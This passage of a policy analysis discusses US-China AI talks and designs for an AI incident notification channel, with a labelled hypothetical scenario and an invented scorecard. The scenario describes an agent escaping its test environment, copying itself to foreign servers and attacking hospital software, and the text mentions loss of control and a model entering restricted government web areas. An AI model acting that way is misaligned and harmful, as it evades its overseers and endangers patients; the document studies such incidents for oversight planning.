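China may also want the chips less than Mallaby assumes. According to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because they have become less urgent for Beijing as China tries to become self-sufficient. That makes the controls a weaker bargaining tool but also less likely to block talks on other subjects.

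Keeping export controls off the agenda leaves open whether to tighten them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that a larger American lead would give companies more time to test their models. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, replies that publicly portraying China's progress as the result of theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. The request is reasonable for an annual meeting, but less so if meetings are frequent. A 30-day pause before each of four meetings a year would rule out new controls for a third of the year. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen despite new chip restrictions, so a pause is not essential for leaders' meetings. It may matter more for Chinese engineers, who could find it harder to get permission to speak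 openly after new restrictions.

Export controls are best left to the trade talks, where, Kimmel notes, officials already discuss them. The Chinese delegation can then raise its complaint there without using up time set aside for AI safety. The separation cannot be complete, because Bessent and He lead both sets of talks.

Model distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is also partly a trade issue. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying models this way without permission. Arguments about who copied what should be left to lawyers and trade officials. But a copied model may have much of the original's ability without all of its safeguards. Testers could study that problem on public models without accusing any company.

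Brookings also advises keeping Chinese access to the most advanced American models off the agenda for now, because it is too politically sensitive in Washington. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear someone could use Anthropic's Mythos against their country and question why they can't have it for normal purposes. Fixing flaws in open-source software, one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought feasible, would address part of that fear. If an American company used its model to find a flaw in software that both countries rely on and told the software's maintainers, Chinese users could install the fix without access to the model.

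## How an incident channel could be built and scored

In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published two designs for exchanging warnings about AI. One is a standing dialogue in which officials would agree on definitions, share information and review incidents. The other is a narrower channel for urgent notices. In their September agreement, Washington and Beijing promised something like both, but they left out most of the details the designs are meant to supply.

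### A dialogue and a channel

Godek and Elmgren call the standing body the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's rules
- setting up procedures for incident notices
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for military and non-military matters. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI companies. The governments would introduce the structure in phases, and definitions are a sensible place to start, given how long the maritime talks went on without agreed rules.

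Tsinghua CISS, where Xiao works, suggests using the categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. Xiao's three groups of topics follow the same categories. Misuse and malfunctions can cause the sudden events an incident channel is meant to handle, while systemic risks such as job losses usually build up slowly.

Elmgren and Koh designed a much narrower notification channel, which the two governments would use voluntarily to exchange technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by non-state actors. They would not use it to blame each other, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. Regular non-emergency messages would keep it in working order.

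The State Department would run the American side of the channel with technical support from CAISI. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead it. The American side could follow the example of the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department director and a military deputy. In the AI version, the deputy would come from CAISI, so someone who understands AI models would work next to someone who can contact a foreign government. But the Treasury leads the current talks, so Bessent would have to hand the channel to another department.

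The channel would have three tiers, based on the Frontier Model Forum's (2026) distinctions between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Officials would share information when, for example, they describe a new way that agents escape from test environments, and report an incident when a particular agent has escaped. The developer usually leads incident response, which involves containing the damage and recovering from it, so a government channel would mostly help responders in the two countries find and understand each other.

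| | Risk and Incident Dialogue | Notification channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Main work** | Definitions, information, procedures, reviews | Urgent notices and routine messages |
| **Participants** | Officials, cybersecurity specialists, companies | Civilian agencies with technical staff |
| **Armed forces** | Military subgroups and adapted defense channels | Not hosts |
| **When active** | Regular meetings | When incidents occur, with routine exchanges in between |

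The designs differ most on the role of the armed forces. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the maritime talks and the Defense Telephone Link to cover military AI in the physical world, such as in ships and aircraft. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. The two ideas can be combined if civilians run the line and defense officials can send messages on it. Otherwise, a warning about a malfunctioning drone would have to go through the telephone link, where China has refused calls.

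Some analysts doubt that either design would work. A commentary in China-US Focus called an AI hotline "of questionable value" because earlier crisis lines had problems. Asia Society warned that if agencies can't evaluate models or define thresholds, leaders will end up with "a channel rather than a process". Brookings thought that a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyberattacks, biosecurity and military escalation was too much to expect from the next phase of talks. The Brookings objection hardly applies to the notification channel, which has no red lines, and only drills and real use can resolve the other two.

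### Deciding what to report

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Gradual problems, such as a model that slowly becomes less accurate, don't count. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the American proposal in New York covered incidents that threaten national security. Each government could interpret that phrase to suit itself.

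The wording of the definition would determine which incidents the channel covers. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of the Australian government website, and that OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. This case would probably fall outside Elmgren and Koh's definition because it endangered nobody, but a rule that covered every loss of control would include it.

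Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed rule in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They assessed ten incidents against a series of eight criteria, including whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was and whether it could spread across borders. Under this rule, five incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international response. The researchers made these judgments themselves, and other people might have sorted the incidents differently.

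None of the five most serious incidents would fit easily into Elmgren and Koh's channel. Three involved states, including a hacking campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude. The other two, a flood of sexualized deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, built up from many small events. A narrow scope makes the channel easier to agree on, but officials would need another place to discuss these harms.

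Gomez and colleagues also list three events that should trigger a notice before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer losing control of a model. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. California's AI law, by contrast, counts the theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which the developer may never find out about.

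A short list like this would suit the US–China channel because duty officers could apply it quickly, but the two governments would have to negotiate the wording. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), who work at NIST and CAISI, were still presenting proposed definitions of an AI incident, so the US government had no finished standard to offer.

### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American company is training an agent to find security flaws. All the details that follow are invented.

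At 2:00 a.m. in Washington, the company's engineers discover that the agent has left its test environment and copied itself to rented servers abroad. Some copies are breaking into hospital scheduling software in several countries, including at 40 hospitals in China. The engineers stop the original but can't find all the copies. At 3:00 they call CAISI. Much depends on this call because Gomez and colleagues found that developers are usually the only people who can see the danger at this stage, and they have the least incentive to report it.

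A CAISI tester and a State Department duty officer compare the facts with the agreed threshold. The developer has lost control and patients may be in danger, so the officials decide to send a notice without waiting for evidence of harm. They have standing permission to do so without a cabinet secretary's approval.

At 3:40 they send a message in English and Chinese. They use a standard text template, as IAPS recommended in *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, a memo on how to set up the channel quickly. Staff can translate a text carefully, forward it to engineers and check it later, which is harder with a telephone call. The notice contains:

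- the time of discovery, and whether the incident is continuing
- the software under attack, and signs of a break-in that hospitals can look for
- what the Americans know, what they only suspect and how confident they are
- any fix or temporary protection
- a technical contact and the time of the next update

The notice leaves out how the company built the agent and the code that the agent is using to break in.

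A duty officer in Beijing, where it is already afternoon, acknowledges the notice at 3:55 a.m. Washington time. The reply confirms only that the notice has arrived and who is handling it. The officer doesn't need approval from party leaders because both governments agreed on the wording in advance.

By 5:00 Chinese specialists have found signs of a break-in at 12 hospitals. They send CAISI the addresses of the attacking servers. The company uses these to find the remaining copies and shuts down the last one that evening. Each government sends a closing message.

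A month later, officials review the incident in the standing dialogue. They compare the two countries' timelines and find that the company's alarm had gone off six hours before anyone looked at it. They also find that a Chinese translator had taken "contained" to mean the company had deleted every copy. The company changes its alarm system, and the governments revise the template.

Without the notice, Chinese investigators would have seen an American system attacking Chinese hospitals and nothing to suggest it was an accident. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that a technical event could be misread as an attack because the two countries lack shared criteria for sending and answering notices.

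### False alarms, silence and spying

Most alarms will be minor. Suppose CAISI receives 100 alarms from companies in a year and five are real incidents. If officials send notices about 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others, they will send about 14 notices, nine or ten of them false alarms. A second check might lower those rates to 80% and 2%. Officials would then send about six notices, two of them false alarms, but they would miss more real incidents and warn the other side later.

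Provisional notices would reduce this problem. Officials could send a warning at once, state how confident they are, and confirm or withdraw it within 12 hours. Nobody should hold a prompt withdrawal against them, or they will wait until they are certain.

A month without notices is harder to interpret than a false alarm, because it could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, that a company told no one or that a government kept quiet. A monthly test message would at least show that the channel works. Each government could also confirm every month that it knows of no qualifying incident, which would make concealment more embarrassing if it came out later.

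The channel should accept questions as well as warnings. If American officials saw strange traffic from a Chinese data center, they could describe it and ask whether a developer there had reported a fault. If they got no reply within 30 minutes, they would try a second contact and then the embassy. The two governments should agree beforehand that a late reply is not an admission of guilt.

Both governments will also search the notices for intelligence. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials see the talks as a way to learn about China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads that may hesitate to report a weakness.

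Notices can leave out company names. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies anonymity as one of seven design choices. Anonymity offers limited protection here because few companies build the most advanced models, and any notice shows how quickly the sender detected the problem.

A government could also send a false notice to see how its rival reacts, or describe a deliberate attack as an accident. A notice should therefore never protect the sender from investigation. The recipient can check the technical advice, use what works and keep looking for the cause.

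### An invented scorecard

The table scores an imaginary first year of the channel. Every number in it is invented.

| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exchanges attended | 10 of 12 (83%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Notices sent | 6 | 2 |
| Known qualifying incidents | 8 | 3 |
| Reporting rate | 75% | 67% |
| Median time to acknowledge a notice | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Slowest acknowledgement | 50 minutes | 26 hours |
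| Notices sent with enough detail to act on | 5 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| Notices received that led to a change in practice | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |

The two governments kept to the agreement about equally well. The United States reported six of its eight known incidents (75%) and China reported two of its three (67%), so the ratio of their reporting rates is 0.67 / 0.75, or 0.89. The ratio of notices sent, two to six or 0.33, looks one-sided because the United States had more incidents to report.

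That conclusion depends on the number of qualifying incidents, which nobody knows for certain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors incidents worldwide, cautions on its *AI Incidents* page that media and academic reports probably cover only a small part of the total. Chinese law requires some reporting to the authorities, including on illegal content and misuse of models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). But a list of those reports would mix banned posts with dangerous failures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) also found that the country's mechanisms for preparing for AI emergencies remained underdeveloped.

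Independent records can help estimate what is missing. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) suggested using incident data for "nowcasting", or estimating present conditions from incomplete information. A simple method is to check how much two records overlap.

Suppose China sent two notices, and a public database contains two of the three known Chinese incidents. China reported one of those two, or half. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, it had about four in total. Suppose the United States sent six notices, and the database contains six American incidents, four of which the United States reported. If it reported two-thirds of all its incidents, it had nine in total. The table shows how these estimates change the result, and adds a case in which China had many more incidents than anyone knew about.

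| Qualifying incidents | US rate | Chinese rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 8 US, 3 Chinese | 75% | 67% | 0.89 |
| Estimated from overlap: 9 US, 4 Chinese | 67% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Many unknown in China: 9 US, 10 Chinese | 67% | 20% | 0.30 |

The overlap method probably overstates both governments' reporting rates, since officials are more likely to report incidents that journalists will discover anyway. The numbers are also so small that if China had reported its third known incident, its rate would have risen from 67% to 100%.

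Drills avoid this uncertainty because the organizers know how many incidents there are. The organizers could give each government ten fictional company reports, six above the threshold and four below it, and see which ones lead to notices. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. That briefing could become a first exercise in which each side writes the notice it would have wanted to receive.

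A drill shows whether officials can report an incident, but they may be less willing to report a real one that is embarrassing. Later disclosures test willingness better, because court records, company papers or former employees may reveal incidents that a government did not report. Scorers should therefore recalculate the first year's rates at later reviews.

The score for reply speed should include both the median and the longest time, because the median may not reflect the slowest reply. China's median was 50 minutes, but it took 26 hours to acknowledge one notice. If that notice concerned an emergency during a dispute over Taiwan, the delay would matter more than the five faster replies. Fortune (2023) reported that during the March 2009 confrontation at sea, it took about 24 hours for the US and Chinese militaries to speak to each other.

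Engineers who did not write the notices could judge their technical quality by asking whether a recipient could have found and stopped the problem using only the notice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed standard components for AI incident reports that could serve as a checklist. A notice can include every component and still be too vague, so the engineers should judge the content too.

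Changes in practice are the best evidence that the notices were useful, so scorers should ask for examples with dates, such as a software fix, a new test or revised staff instructions. In the invented year, each government acted on half of the notices it received, although China received three times as many.

Scorers should grade each of these indicators separately, because punctual meetings don't make up for an emergency notice that nobody read. Scorers should also decide for themselves which incidents met the reporting threshold. Otherwise, a government could raise its reporting rate by declaring that every incident it failed to report was below the threshold.

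### Review dates and scorers

If the channel opened in January 2027, the governments could agree on four reviews:

- **April 2027:** Has each side named its contacts and answered test messages, including at night and on a public holiday?
- **July 2027:** How did both sides do in the first drill, and does the threshold need to change?
- **January 2028:** What does the first full scorecard show?
- **October 2028:** What does the second scorecard show, and have later disclosures changed the first?

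The last review comes a little early, before a new American president takes office in January 2029, so that the people who ran the channel could leave their successors a record of what worked.

Elmgren and Koh want the agreement to include renewal provisions. Renewal should be automatic unless one government gives six months' notice, because a fixed end date would weaken the incentive to cooperate as the date approached.

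The offices that run the channel should supply the data but not score it. Each government could appoint two security-cleared reviewers who work outside those offices. The two pairs would complete the same form separately and then compare their answers. If they disagreed about whether an incident qualified, the record should include both views. An engineer from a third country, perhaps Singapore, could run the drills, because they would use invented incidents that need not contain secrets. The governments could publish how many exchanges took place and whether both sides answered the test messages, and keep the rest confidential.

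### When one side stops contributing

A missing notice is weak evidence of bad faith. If misses are independent, a government that tries to report every incident but catches only 70% has a 30% chance of missing any one, a 9% chance of missing two in a row and about a 3% chance of missing three. Even three misses could have an innocent explanation if the same understaffed office caused them all. The other government should first ask privately about the missing notice, then propose a joint check of how company reports reach the channel.

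If the problem continues, the United States can share less. It might first hold back detailed lessons about testing, then send fewer specialists to meetings, and finally suspend routine exchanges. At each step, it should explain what would restore the exchange, such as two months of answered test messages and a notice about the incident in question. It should not add tariffs or sanctions, because the other side would find it harder to tell which dispute it had to settle.

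Elmgren and Koh expect some Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best safeguard is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk, so that neither wants to use the channel as leverage. Although negotiators can't write a shared sense of risk into an agreement, they can keep emergency notices out of any bargain.

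Each side should keep sending those notices even if the other has stopped. In the hospital example, the Americans warned China partly to protect the United States from retaliation for an accident. Withholding the notice to punish Beijing would have endangered Americans as well as Chinese patients. A lesson about testing mainly helps the recipient, so withholding it harms the sender much less.

China could exploit this arrangement by receiving every American warning and sending none. The United States would still be better off than if it left its own accidents unexplained, and it could respond by cutting back the routine exchanges. A more serious danger is that leaders might take greater risks because they expect the channel to work.

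A commentary in War on the Rocks argues for keeping crisis lines even though Beijing rarely uses them during crises. It cites 1950, when Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War but did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously. The United States and the Soviet Union later used their hotline dozens of times. An emergency line for AI would cost little to keep open, but officials would have to keep testing it and have a plan for unanswered calls.
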